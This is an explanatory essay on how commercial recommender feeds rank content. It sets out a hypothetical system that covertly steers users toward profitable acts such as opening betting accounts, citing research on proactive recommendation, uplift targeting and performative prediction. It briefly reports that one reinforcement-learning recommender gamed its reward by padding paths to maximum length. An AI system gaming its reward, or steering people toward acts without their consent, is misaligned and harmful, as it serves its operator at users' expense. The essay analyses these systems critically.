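# Recommender systems that steer users towards profitable behaviour without their consent

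## How a commercial feed chooses what to show

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as videos, posts or products, for each user. Most people encounter one as a feed, the sequence of items that appears as they scroll through Facebook, TikTok or X (formerly Twitter). Music services, online shops and news sites also use recommenders. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy et al., 2022) traces modern recommenders to the 1990s. The need for them has grown with the number of items available.

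Operators usually describe their feeds as personalised, meaning that the system ranks items by how well it predicts they will suit what the user already wants. But an operator could use the same machinery to steer a person, without their knowledge or consent, towards a particular act that earns the operator money, such as opening a trading account. The system would choose what the person sees, and for how long, to bring about that act. We will call this system the hypothetical recommender. Ordinary feeds already use many of its parts, so we start with what happens when someone refreshes one.

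### One refresh, step by step

X is the easiest case to follow because it is the only major social network to have published parts of its ranking code. Researchers quoted in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) said the January 2026 release was little help in understanding the feed. Later releases contained more, and one in August included the numbers the ranking code uses.

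When a user refreshes X's "For You" feed, the system first gathers candidates, meaning posts it might show. According to X, one component supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and a second searches posts from all other accounts. The second component converts the user's history and each post into long lists of numbers, then picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's. This method is crude but needs little computation, which is essential because the pool on a large platform can run to billions of items. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked authors and posts containing muted words.

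A much larger model then uses the user's history to estimate how likely they are to like each remaining post, reply to it, repost it, linger on it, follow or mute its author, or report it to moderators. The industry calls most of these reactions "engagement", which means the user reactions that a platform records and counts, such as clicks, likes, shares and viewing time.

The system then combines the predictions into one score per post. It multiplies each probability by a fixed number, a weight, and adds up the results:

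score = Σ (weight of action × probability of action)

The feed sorts the posts by score and makes some adjustments. For example, a second post by the same author keeps only 62.5% of its score, so that one prolific account doesn't fill the screen. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of the August code, the feed gathers a few thousand candidates, selects 50 and shows 35.

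Other platforms work similarly. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) gives the typical sequence as moderation, candidate generation, ranking and re-ranking. On Facebook's short-video feed, Reels, a lightweight model cuts the pool to between 10 and 100 videos before the main predictions begin, according to Meta's public description, *Facebook Reels AI system* (last updated June 2026).

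Finally, the platform logs how the user responded to the feed, and the log becomes training data. Meta's *Friend bubbles enhancing social discovery on Facebook Reels* (2026) describes a "continuous feedback loop" in which reactions to a new feature flow back into the training of the ranking models. The next version of the model therefore learns from how people responded to a feed that the previous version chose. This makes the data partly a record of the system's own choices, which matters a good deal for whether a feed follows its users' tastes or forms them.

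### What one weight can do

The model learns the probabilities from data, but people at the company set the weights and can change them in an afternoon.

*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in August 2026 X gave a like a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a follow 4, a reply 5, and sharing a post by copying its link 20. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists weights of −43.2 for tapping "not interested" and −234 for reporting a post. X multiplies each weight by the predicted probability that this particular viewer will take that action, not by the number of likes or reports the post has already collected. X's developers added a note to the code to correct people who had begun to repeat that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking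 a post and a 0.005% chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the post's score and the report subtracts about 0.012.

This example applies three of X's weights to three invented videos, using invented predictions about them. The weights are 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, and 0.004 for each second the user is expected to spend on the post, a figure from *A Like Is Worth 0.5*. The last column shows the scores if someone at the company triples only the weight on viewing time, to 0.012.

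| Video | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Expected seconds | Score at 0.004 per second | Score at 0.012 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke | 30% | 3% | 10 | 0.34 (first) | 0.42 (third) |
| Football clip | 10% | 3% | 20 | 0.28 (second) | 0.44 (second) |
| Furniture repair | 6% | 1% | 40 | 0.24 (third) | 0.56 (first) |

The joke's first score, for instance, is 0.5 × 0.30 + 5 × 0.03 + 0.004 × 10 = 0.34. Tripling one weight reverses the order, even though the videos, the user and every prediction about the user stay the same. What goes at the top of a feed therefore depends both on what the user is likely to enjoy and on somebody's decision about which reactions count, and for how much.

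Platforms also adjust their weights often, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* noted when Twitter first published a formula in 2023. By early December 2026, a like on X had a weight of 0.708 and "not interested" had a weight of −55.72, according to Mick in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's running commentary on the code. Meta's public description of Reels lists the predictions but not their weights, so outsiders can't do this calculation for Facebook.

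### Why platforms count seconds

Dwell time is how long a user stays on an item or in the feed. Here it is only a measurement, though an operator could also try to control it.

Viewing time is useful partly because a feed can measure it for every view. Most people who watch a video tap nothing, so a system that learns only from likes learns nothing from most views. Viewing time is also harder to manipulate than clicks, which show only that a title or picture looked promising. YouTube moved from clicks towards watch time in 2012 for roughly that reason. Viewing time is also closely tied to revenue for any company that sells advertising, since a longer visit has room for more adverts.

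The predictions listed in Meta's description of Reels include how long a user is likely to watch a reel, whether they will watch it or skip it, whether they will finish it, whether they will go on to another reel, and whether they will keep watching after opening one in full screen. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* includes a prediction of how long a user will spend in reels after tapping one in the home feed. Several of these predictions are more about the rest of the visit than about the video itself. Moehring and colleagues report that TikTok's two key metrics are time spent and retention, meaning whether users come back.

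X is less of an exception than it looks, even though it gives viewing time a weight of only 0.004 per second. At that rate, it takes 125 seconds of expected viewing to match a like that is certain to happen. But every post gets some viewing time and few get a like, so the small weight applies to a much bigger quantity. In the table above, viewing time already supplies two-thirds of the repair video's score before anyone changes the weight.

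Dwell time counts a second spent in irritation the same as a second spent in delight, so Moehring and colleagues class it as an ambiguous signal. Meta's engineers acknowledge a similar problem in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026), writing that models trained only on likes, watch time and similar signals favour short-term value over people's true interests. They asked randomly chosen users one question ("To what extent does this video match your interests?"), trained a small model to predict everyone else's answers, and added its predictions to the final ranking formula. How well engagement reflects what people want bears on whether using a feed amounts to consenting to it.

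### Where the money comes in

Platforms charge for advertising in two broad ways. They can charge for each thousand times an advert appears, or only when somebody clicks, installs an app or buys. In the second case, the platform has to predict how likely that result is before it can decide which advert to show. In the simplest version, it multiplies the price by the probability. An advert that earns the platform $2 per click, shown to someone with a 1% chance of clicking, is worth 2 cents. An advert that earns it $40 for each new account, shown to someone with a 0.1% chance of opening one, is worth 4 cents and wins the slot. The arithmetic is the same as in the weighted sum, but now the advertiser chooses the action.

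Meta's revenue was $64.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 26% more than a year earlier (Meta, 2026). Over the same period, the number of adverts shown rose by 10% and the average price of each by 14%, according to *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元*, a Chinese report on the results (杨, 2026). Together, these increases account for nearly all the growth in revenue. More viewing makes room for more adverts, and better prediction of results can raise what an advertiser will pay for each, but these figures alone don't show how much the recommender contributed to either increase. Time spent watching video on Facebook in the United States rose by more than 20% in a year, according to Meta's *Finding and Sharing Reels on Facebook Just Got Easier and More Fun* (2025).

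Payment and profit can also affect how ordinary items are ranked. A seller or creator may pay for a higher position, which is called paid placement, or the operator can include its own profit in the ranking score. Suppose a shop sells two kettles. The first has a 5% chance of selling to this visitor and earns the shop €4, while the second has a 3% chance and earns €10. The first kettle ranks higher by likelihood of purchase, but the second ranks higher by expected profit (€0.30 against €0.20). Neither ranking would look unusual to the visitor.

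De Biasio, Navarin and Jannach (2023), in *Economic Recommender Systems*, reviewed 135 papers on recommenders that use price and profit information to raise an organisation's profitability directly. They distinguish between designs that profit by helping customers find what suits them and designs built around the company's own goals. They write that algorithms of the second kind "may not recommend what is best for users". The main constraint they describe is the risk that customers who notice recommendations leaning towards whatever is most profitable may lose trust and leave, so many designs balance profit against relevance.

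It is less clear how much of this happens in social feeds. Stray and colleagues judged in 2022 that direct optimisation for profit was best developed in online shopping, and that services funded by advertising often use one recommender for content and another for adverts. X's code is consistent with this. It ranks the posts first and then inserts adverts among them, reordering some posts so that each advert sits next to inoffensive material. The separation is an engineering convention, though, and is not mathematically necessary.

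### Tests, and learning by trial and error

A platform's staff run an A/B test to find out whether a change to the feed works. They split users at random into two groups, give one the existing feed and the other the changed feed, and compare what the groups do. Because the assignment is random, a clear difference between large groups is very probably an effect of the change. Meta tested its survey-based score this way on more than 10 million users. High survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

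Everything improved together in that case. The decision is harder when a change leads people to rate the feed more highly but use it less. Moehring and colleagues point out that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage, which suggests that teams tend to reject such changes. A/B testing is therefore also a kind of optimiser. If staff keep the changes that raise a given metric and drop the rest, a few hundred tests will move the feed towards raising that metric, even if it appears nowhere in the ranking formula. A two-week test can't detect an effect that takes a year to appear, so Moehring and colleagues want platforms to keep "holdout" groups of users whom they exempt from changes for 12 months or more.

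The weighted sum has a blind spot of its own. It scores each post separately, as if nothing came afterwards. Reinforcement learning deals with the whole series: it trains a system by trial and error to collect the most reward over many actions. It has a small vocabulary, which carries over easily to feeds:

- The *state* is what the system has to go on at a given moment, such as the user's history and how long they have been scrolling.
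- The *action* is the choice it makes, here the next item to show.
- The *reward* is a number that follows each action, for example the seconds the user then watched.
- The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. Training changes the policy.
- The *discount factor*, written γ and set between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count.

Training pushes the policy towards the largest expected total of

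reward now + γ × next reward + γ² × the one after + …

Suppose one video would hold a user for 60 seconds, after which they would close the app. Another would hold them for 30 seconds and lead to three more videos of 30 seconds each. If the discount factor γ is 0, only the current video counts, so the first scores 60 and the second 30. If γ is 0.9, the second scores 30 + 27 + 24.3 + 21.9, or about 103. The two score equally when γ is roughly 0.54. Meta's predictions about whether a user will keep watching are a hand-built step towards counting future viewing, because they add the rest of the visit to a single video's score.

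A system that learns by trial and error must sometimes show an item whose effect it can't yet predict well. X already does this to a small extent, occasionally moving a post by a little-known author up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed.

The same scheme works for adverts. A system can learn for each user whether to insert an advert at a given point, which one to show, and how far down to place it, rather than following fixed rules. The reward might be the advertising revenue minus a penalty if the user leaves. A policy that maximises long-term reward would then hold an advert back from someone who is about to close the app and show it a few minutes later, when they have settled in. The reward can also be based on any other event the platform can log, such as a purchase or a newly opened account.

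## A recommender built to produce a chosen behaviour

A feed trained on newly opened accounts uses the same machinery as one trained on viewing time. Only the reward differs, and whoever sets the reward decides what the feed is for. The hypothetical recommender is a system of this kind that meets five conditions:

1. The operator has fixed a target behaviour, meaning a particular act it wants users to perform, such as opening an account or buying a product.
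2. The system controls what each user sees and, at least partly, for how long.
3. The system records how each user responds and uses that record to choose what to show them next.
4. The operator earns money when users perform the target behaviour.
5. Users have not agreed to this steering, and the operator has not told them plainly what outcome the system is there to produce.

All five conditions must hold. A betting advert on television fails the third, because the broadcaster shows everyone the same thing and learns nothing about individual viewers. A health service that steers people towards booking a vaccination fails the fourth if it earns nothing from the bookings. A feed that ranks videos only by how well they suit each user fails the first, because nobody has chosen a behaviour for it to produce.

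The definition doesn't require the target behaviour to be harmful, the videos to be false or the steering to succeed. It also covers cases where the operator only sets the reward and leaves the training to find a sequence that works, so a system could learn to steer people in ways that no engineer designed.

### A feed that sells betting accounts

A hypothetical free video app has a million users, and a bookmaker pays it $100 for each user who opens a betting account through it. While the feed ranks videos by users' taste alone, 0.5% of users open an account, so the app earns $500,000 from 5,000 accounts. The app's staff then add the bookmaker's fee to the feed's reward, and the rate rises to 0.8%, or 8,000 accounts. The steering has produced 3,000 extra accounts and an extra $300,000 for the app.

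The rise of 0.3 percentage points is the uplift, which is how much the feed changes the probability of an act. It is worth an average of 30 cents per user, so the steering is profitable as long as it costs the app less than that in lost advertising and other expenses. The steering is also very hard for users to notice. Some 992,000 of them never open an account, and the 8,000 who do can't know whether they would have done so anyway. The app can't tell either, and can only estimate how many accounts were opened because of the feed by running an A/B test.

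One of the extra 3,000 might be a man who follows football and has never placed a bet. His feed starts to show clips of pundits predicting scores. A week later it adds fans arguing over their own predictions, then a comedian's sketch about an absurd winning bet. On Saturday, ten minutes before kick-off, he sees a 15-second video with a link to the bookmaker. He might have enjoyed any of these videos in an ordinary feed, but here the operator has chosen which ones he sees, in what order and when.

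### Dwell time as a means of control

The hypothetical recommender can control dwell time most simply by choosing videos by length. A feed can fill ten minutes with one ten-minute video or forty 15-second ones. The long video may keep someone in the app until a particular moment, such as kick-off. The short ones let the system learn from forty reactions and adjust what it shows after each one.

Autoplay starts the next video unless the user intervenes, so continuing takes less effort than stopping. Infinite scroll similarly removes the end of the page. The European Commission called both features addictive, along with push notifications and the personalised recommender, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026). An operator can also switch autoplay off at a chosen moment, which gives the user a natural place to stop.

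Pacing is how often the feed returns to a theme. Showing a betting clip every third video would probably annoy most people, but one in thirty might pass as variety. Because the system records each user's reactions, it can set a different pace for each person and show the theme less often when someone starts skipping.

The choice of the next video can affect how long a visit lasts, even when nothing else changes. *WatchLens* (2026), which describes a platform for experiments on video recommendation, includes a small demonstration. Two groups had the same main feed, pool of videos and interface, and the researchers varied only the rule that picked videos on the page where people watch. With a rule based on similarity, people watched more videos per session and stopped less often after a single one. Total watch time showed the largest relative change. The study was about session length, though,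 and the researchers weren't trying to influence what people did afterwards.

An app that sells advertising by the view usually earns more from longer visits, but one that earns $100 per account may earn more from shorter ones. Once the football fan has tapped the bookmaker's link, another video would distract him, so the app profits most if he leaves the feed. Someone who looked only for excessive viewing would find nothing wrong with that session and might even count it as an improvement.

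Of the ways to steer users, researchers have most directly studied the order of recommendations, in a field called proactive recommendation. *Influential Recommender System* (Zhu, Ge and colleagues, 2022) describes a model designed to lead a user to a film or musical artist chosen in advance, through a series of intermediate recommendations. In the paper's example, a man who has watched *Inception* and *The Matrix* gets *The Abyss*, *The Terminator*, *Avatar* and *Titanic*, and then the target, the romance *The Notebook*. The model also estimates how receptive each user is to influence, and leads more receptive users to the target more directly.

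In a simulation based on film-rating histories, the system reached a randomly chosen target film within 20 steps for 25.9% of users, compared with at most 0.6% for ordinary recommenders. The simulation assumes that users accept every suggestion, so the 25.9% measures how often the system could build a path to the film, not how many people would have followed it. But a separate model, used to simulate the users' tastes, predicted more interest in the target by the end of the path.

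Later systems make the delay more deliberate. *Leveraging LLMs for Influence Path Planning in Proactive Recommendation* (2024) asks a language model to write the path, forbids it to recommend the target straight away, and sets a minimum number of steps. *ProRL* (Hou, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a system to guide people to a "platform-specified target item". One of the paper's examples of a platform that might want this is a streaming service that has just bought an exclusive jazz catalogue.

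In Hou and colleagues' first attempts, the system was giving everyone nearly identical paths of the maximum length, ten items, within a few hundred training steps. Each extra item raised the reward a little on average, so adding items was an easier way to increase it than choosing better ones. They corrected for this by subtracting the average reward of a step, and in their full method the paths on the film data settled at about four items. Without the correction, the system scored 97% on simulated viewers' acceptance of the films along the way, against 85% with it, but it raised their predicted interest in the target much less.

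This research covers the first condition and, with simulated users, much of the second and third. It leaves open how the target is chosen. *Proactive Guiding Strategy for Item-side Fairness in Interactive Recommendation* (2026), which describes a way to steer users so that neglected items get a fairer share of attention, notes that most earlier work doesn't clearly specify this. In the betting feed, the $100 fee determines the target.

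These simulations also don't test whether a recommender can lead someone from watching a romance to opening a betting account, which is a different kind of act. Zhu and colleagues left shopping data out of their tests because it is impractical to lead someone to one purchase by having them make several others first. A video feed doesn't have that problem, since every step before opening the account is free.

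### Chollet's loop, and the reply to it

In a Twitter thread in March 2018, François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued that Facebook could both measure its users and control what they read, and that anyone who can do both can set up "an optimization loop for human behavior". The operator observes users' current state, adjusts what they see, and repeats this until they show the opinions and behaviour it wants. Chollet described this as reinforcement learning in which the system learns to control its users. National Herald's *Google staffer’s Twitter appeal to not help Facebook’s scary AI research* reproduces the thread in full.

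Chollet was mainly worried about politics. He wrote that if Facebook chose people's news for many years, it would in effect control their political beliefs. He thought mass control hadn't already happened mainly because AI was still too weak, and wrote that advertising systems across the industry ran on logistic regression, a simple statistical method, until 2015. The models that now rank posts on X and videos on Facebook are much more advanced, though a model that predicts clicks better doesn't necessarily make people easier to persuade.

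The Verge's *If Facebook controls your mind* made roughly this reply, arguing that he had overstated Facebook's power because people get their news from many sources and their political beliefs are tied to their identity. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told the site that "persuasion is very difficult" and cited an estimate that seeing one more political advert shifts the votes of about two people in 10,000. Later evidence is consistent with this. Fortune (2023) reported that research with unusual access to Facebook and Instagram data found that popular proposals for changing the algorithms did not sway political attitudes.

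The Verge also objected that Chollet had singled out Facebook when Google, his own employer, also collects personal data and sells advertising. Chollet had already defended the choice on Twitter, after the journalist Glenn Greenwald pointed out that Google also exploits AI with little public oversight. According to the magazine Nautilus, Chollet replied that only Facebook combined an opaque news feed with large-scale experiments on mood and opinion and "morally bankrupt leadership". Who was right matters little here, because any company can meet the five conditions.

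The objection about persuasion matters more. It seems strong against the claim that a feed can control someone's worldview, but it is much weaker against the betting feed, which needs only a small change in one act by a few people. The example assumes that steering moves 30 people in 10,000, which is 15 times Nyhan's figure. That could be too high. It could also be too low, because a feed can show someone hundreds of videos rather than one advert, and a betting account is less a part of most people's identity than their vote. The Verge itself acknowledges that it is far easier to get someone to switch brands than to switch parties. If the effect were only two in 10,000, an app with a million users would gain 200 accounts and $20,000, which may not be worth the trouble, but an app with a billion users would gain $20 million.

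### Software whose reward depends on the user

*An Analysis of the Interaction Between Intelligent Software Agents and Human Users* (Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman, 2018) describes the loop more exactly. The software chooses an action, such as offering a particular video. The person's response reveals something about them and determines how much reward the software receives. Then the cycle repeats.

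They model the choice with a standard formula from decision theory, which is a more general form of the weighted sum in an ordinary feed. For an action *a* in the current state *s*:

expected value of *a* = Σ (probability of outcome, given *a* and *s*) × (value of that outcome to the software)

It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose the betting feed has two videos. A football clip will bring in 1 cent of advertising and won't affect the chance of a new betting account. A clip of a tipster celebrating a win carries no advertising, but it raises the chance of a new account by 0.05 percentage points, which at $100 per account is worth 5 cents. It also brings a 20% risk that the viewer closes the app, which would lose 10 cents of later advertising, an expected loss of 2 cents. The tipster clip is worth 3 cents and the football clip 1 cent, so the feed shows the tipster clip.

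The viewer's enjoyment affects this sum only through the risk that he leaves. If he were equally annoyed and stayed, the tipster would be worth the full 5 cents. Burr and colleagues make the more general point that the software may model what the user values without those values being part of its objective.

The paper also sorts influence by how it works. Coercion removes options, as when a user can't skip a promotional video. Deception gives the user a false idea of what an option is worth, as clickbait does. In trading, the software offers something that benefits both sides. Nudging exploits people's biases and mental shortcuts without misleading them or changing the price, and it may or may not be good for them. Long exposure can also change what people want or believe, as when the football fan comes to enjoy betting for its own sake. The paper calls this a second-order effect.

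The betting feed could fall under several of these headings, depending on the videos. It deceives if a clip misrepresents the odds. It trades if the man would have been glad of a betting account and hadn't heard of this one. It nudges if a stream of winners makes winning seem more common than it is, although many people would call that deception too, and it is hard to say where manipulation begins. None of these categories depends directly on whether the man agreed to the steering or knew about it, but the fifth condition does.

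### Four test cases

Consent and stated purpose can come apart, which gives four combinations.

In the first case, a woman learning Spanish asks her language app to push her to practise every day. The app tells her that it will choose her lessons and reminders to get her to do so. She has consented and knows the purpose. The app may still use all the levers described above, such as short lessons on days when she seems tired, or a lesson that starts by itself when the last one ends. The company that runs it may also profit, if people who practise are more likely to renew their subscriptions.

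In the second, a video app shows adverts for a bookmaker. They are labelled as adverts and carry a plain notice that the app selects them to get people to open betting accounts. Viewers know the purpose, but nobody has asked whether they agree to it.

In the third case, a user ticks a box that reads "optimise my feed as you see fit", and the operator steers him towards a betting account without mentioning betting. He has agreed to something, but people could dispute how much his agreement covers.

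The fourth case is the betting feed, with neither consent nor a stated purpose. Only this one is the hypothetical recommender.

| Case | Who chooses the target behaviour | Consent | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language app | The user, by asking for it | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled betting adverts | The operator, for a bookmaker | No | Yes |
| "Optimise my feed as you see fit" | The operator | Yes, in general terms | No |
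| Betting feed | The operator | No | No |
| Ordinary personalisation | Nobody | Varies | Varies |

The cases also differ in how much harm they can do, because betting can ruin people in a way that learning Spanish can't. Anyone who approves of the language app and objects to the betting feed may therefore be reacting to the betting. Swapping the behaviours is one way to check. A language app could secretly steer people towards paid lessons, and a keen gambler could ask for a feed that gets him to bet more. If the secret language app still seems wrong, the objection isn't only to gambling.

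Ordinary personalisation differs from all four cases because it has no target behaviour. It may be no better than the betting feed on consent or openness, since a platform can rank videos by taste without asking anyone or explaining how. Removing the bookmaker's fee would show the difference. A feed that ranks by taste alone would stay the same, while the betting feed would drop the tipster and show the football clip. The labelled adverts would also disappear. For the language app, the equivalent test is to remove the woman's request, because that set the target.

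Many commercial feeds are borderline cases. If an app earns its money from advertising and ranks videos by how long people will watch, the operator profits from watching itself. Counting "keep watching" as a target behaviour would mean that a large share of existing feeds met the first four conditions, and whether the term applied to them would then depend on what their users had agreed to and been told. Under the narrower reading, which fits the betting feed better, the term applies only when the target is a particular act that the operator has picked out and that the user did not come to the app to do. People do open a video app to watch videos, though it is less clear whether they mean to watch for three hours.

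## Predicting what people will do and causing them to do it

The operator of the betting feed could use its records for three tasks. It could predict who will open a betting account, or find the people who would be more likely to open one if the feed showed them a particular video. It could also make a prediction about someone and then choose videos that cause it to come true. These tasks pick out different people and need different evidence, but critics of feeds often treat them as one, and engineers might do all three with the same data and much the same software.

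### Who will act, and who can be moved

Suppose the app can show the bookmaker's video to one of two groups, each with 100,000 users. In group A, 9% of people will open an account if they don't see the video and 10% will if they do. In group B, the video raises the rate from 1% to 4%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts without the video | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Accounts with the video | 10,000 | 4,000 |
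| Extra accounts | 1,000 | 3,000 |

A system that predicts who will open an account picks group A, whose members are more likely to open one with or without the video. A system that targets people by uplift picks group B, where the video produces three times as many extra accounts. At $100 per account, choosing group B is worth $200,000 more to the app.

That assumes the bookmaker pays for every account the app's users open. If it pays only for accounts that people open after watching the video, the app earns $1 million from group A and $400,000 from group B, so simple prediction is more profitable. Most of the $1 million is for accounts that people would have opened anyway, so the bookmaker pays $1,000 for each extra account in group A, compared with about $133 in group B. This gives it a good reason to ask for a randomised test. The payment terms can therefore affect whether a feed learns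 to change what people do or only to predict it.

Ordinary records can be very misleading about the video's effect. If the feed had shown the video to everyone in group A and nobody in group B, 10% of viewers would have opened an account, compared with 1% of non-viewers. The video would have seemed to add nine percentage points, but it would have raised group A's rate by only one, from 9% to 10%.

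The computer scientist Judea Pearl devised a notation that keeps the two apart. P(account | video) is the rate among people who happened to see the video, whatever the reason. P(account | do(video)) is the rate if the operator steps in and shows it to them. The "do" marks an intervention. For people with characteristics *x*, such as their age and viewing history:

uplift(*x*) = P(account | do(video), *x*) − P(account | do(no video), *x*)

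Nobody can observe what the same person would do both with and without a recommendation, so the operator has to run an A/B test and compare similar people in the two groups. Statisticians call the average difference in behaviour between them the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE.

### How much it helps to target by uplift

In practice, uplift doesn't always beat prediction as clearly as in the example. *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (Athey, Keleher and Spiess, 2023) analysed an experiment with more than 53,000 students at community colleges in New York. Randomly chosen students got texts and emails reminding them to renew their financial aid applications before a deadline. In 2017, the reminders raised the share who applied on time from 37% to 43%.

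The researchers then worked out which students the colleges should have reminded if they could have reached only half. Reminding a random half would have produced half of the total gain. Reminding the half least likely to apply on their own, who might seem to need it most, would have produced less than a third. Choosing students with a model that estimated each student's uplift directly would have produced 68%. A simpler model, which combined a prediction of who would apply anyway with a single estimate of how much a reminder shifts the odds, would have produced about 75%.

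But sending reminders to the students *most* likely to apply also worked well. Athey and colleagues think the reminders had the most effect on people who were already close to applying. A reminder is a weak nudge, so it does little to persuade students who aren't interested.

The same may be true of betting. Suppose the video multiplies everyone's odds of opening an account by the same factor. In group A, the rise from 9% to 10% multiplies the odds by about 1.12. In group B, that factor would raise the rate from 1% to only 1.12%, or about 120 extra accounts instead of 3,000, and the predictor would have been right to pick group A. Group B's much larger rise needs a special explanation, such as that its members would enjoy betting but had never thought of it. *When Do Experiments Improve Treatment Prioritization?* (2022) describes the evidence on whether targeting by estimated effects works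 better as mixed. So an operator that only predicts may still show the video to many of the people whose behaviour it can change.

At least one very large feed targets users by uplift. Zhai, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe the system, used at the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou, in *Heterogeneous Multi-treatment Uplift Modeling for Trade-off Optimization in Short-Video Recommendation*. The engineers had two additional scoring rules for videos. One favoured time spent in the app, and the other favoured the number of videos viewed, which they treat as the commercial measure. When they applied either rule to everybody, it improved one figure but worsened the other. The first rule raised time in the app by 0.125% but cut video views by 0.227%.

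They therefore ran randomised trials and used about six million records to estimate how each rule changed the behaviour of different users. The system now turns a rule on for a user only if the weighted sum of its estimated benefits passes a threshold. In A/B tests at two stages of the feed, lasting 13 and 8 days, time in the app rose by 0.044% and 0.073%, and video views rose very slightly. Kuaishou then deployed the system fully, and it serves hundreds of millions of users a day.

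These effects are small. For someone who spends an hour a day in the app, 0.073% is less than three seconds. But the tests compared the new system with a feed that Kuaishou had already optimised heavily, so they measure what better targeting added, not how much the whole feed influences people. The system was designed to increase viewing, and the study did not examine behaviour outside the app. However, Zhai and colleagues also tested the method on past data from an advertising company and from an online shop that gave out vouchers, and it could equally be used to increase the number of newly opened accounts.

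### Making a prediction come true

A prediction can change what it predicts without anyone planning it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a model that predicts a visitor will like a video. The site then displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. A traffic forecast can instead make itself wrong, because drivers who hear that a road is clear may fill it. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that people design automated decision systems in general to predict, but that the systems act as interventions when used.

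Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a new model's error into two parts:

error in use = error on people as they were + change in error as people respond to the model

A company can reduce the first part by learning more about people. It can reduce the second by moving people to where the model makes fewer mistakes, which the two researchers call steering. Unlike the betting feed's steering, this kind doesn't require anyone to want people to act in a particular way. *Performative Power* (2022) relates the distinction between learning and steering to how companies choose their models. Training on past data involves only learning, but choosing between models by A/B test also rewards any gains a model makes by changing its users.

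*How to "Improve" Prediction Using Behavior Modification* (Shmueli and Tafti, 2020) describes how a platform could deliberately push users' behaviour towards its predictions. In its fictitious example, a ride-sharing company wants to sell risk scores for its drivers to an insurer, and measures risk by how much each driver uses the app while driving. The company predicts next week's use for a sample of drivers and gives the insurer the predictions. During the week, it sends each driver more or fewer notifications to bring their behaviour closer to the prediction. It then shows the insurer how accurate the predictions were.

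Their analysis starts with a standard result in statistics. The expected prediction error is the average squared difference between what people do and what the model predicted, and it has three parts:

expected error = noise + bias² + variance

- *Noise* is the variation among people whose records look the same to the model. One driver gets a call from his mother and another doesn't.
- *Bias* is the average behaviour of such people minus the model's average prediction for them. It arises when the model has the wrong form, for instance if it fits a straight line to a curve.
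- *Variance* is how much the prediction would change if the company had trained the model on a different sample.

The formula takes people's behaviour as given. Shmueli and Tafti add an intervention, do(B), where B is something the platform does, such as sending notifications:

expected error under do(B) = new noise + (CATE + bias)² + variance

CATE is again the average change that the intervention causes, now measured in minutes instead of percentage points. The noise may also change, because the intervention can make people more or less alike. The variance stays the same because the model doesn't change.

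Suppose drivers with a certain record use the app while driving for an average of 20 minutes a week, but the model predicts 30. The bias is −10. Suppose also that the noise is 36 and the variance is 4. The error is then:

| | Noise | (CATE + bias)² | Variance | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 36 | (0 − 10)² = 100 | 4 | 140 |
| Notifications add 10 minutes | 36 | (10 − 10)² = 0 | 4 | 40 |
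| Notifications add 10 minutes and make drivers more alike | 9 | (10 − 10)² = 0 | 4 | 13 |

The model predicts 30 minutes in every row. The measured error falls by more than 90%, although the company has learned nothing more about its drivers, and they now spend 50% more time on the app while driving. If the notifications added 20 minutes, usage would overshoot the prediction and the middle term would return to 100.

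Reinforcement learning suits this task well because the reward can be how closely each driver's behaviour matches the fixed prediction. Shmueli and Tafti point out that a team under pressure to show accurate results might set such a reward without thinking about how the system would maximise it.

The deal would be bad for the insurer. The scores it bought would be less accurate because they would be for other drivers, whose behaviour the company wasn't adjusting. The insurer's own A/B test probably wouldn't reveal the adjustments, because random assignment would spread the adjusted drivers evenly across both groups. The insurer also wants fewer dangerous drivers, but the company has been causing the dangerous driving it predicted.

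The betting feed's operator has no such interest in accurate predictions. For a yes-or-no act, an operator makes its predictions come true more often by pushing each person towards the likelier outcome. For nearly everyone in the feed, that is *not* opening an account. Steering people towards betting makes them harder to predict. A common measure of the uncertainty in a yes-or-no act is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is its probability. Raising group B's rate from 1% to 4% increases this from 0.0099 to 0.0384, almost fourfold. An operator that sells forecasts and one that sells accounts could therefore want opposite things from the same user.

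### The claim that companies sell certainty

In her book *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019), Shoshana Zuboff, a business scholar at Harvard, made the best-known argument that prediction leads to control. She argues that technology companies collect records of people's behaviour, turn them into predictions and sell these to other businesses. In an interview with CoinDesk, she described the companies as "selling certainty to their customers", in a market where the companies with the best predictions win. Competition first leads them to collect more data, then more kinds of data. Eventually, she told The Intercept (2019), they find that the most predictive data come from intervening in people's lives to shape what they do. In a text for Nesta, a British innovation foundation, she calls this last stage "economies of action".

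Shmueli and Tafti quote the law professor Frank Pasquale, who saw the same incentive in a Facebook service that predicted people's loyalty to brands. He worried that once Facebook had made a prediction, it would have "a financial interest in making it true".

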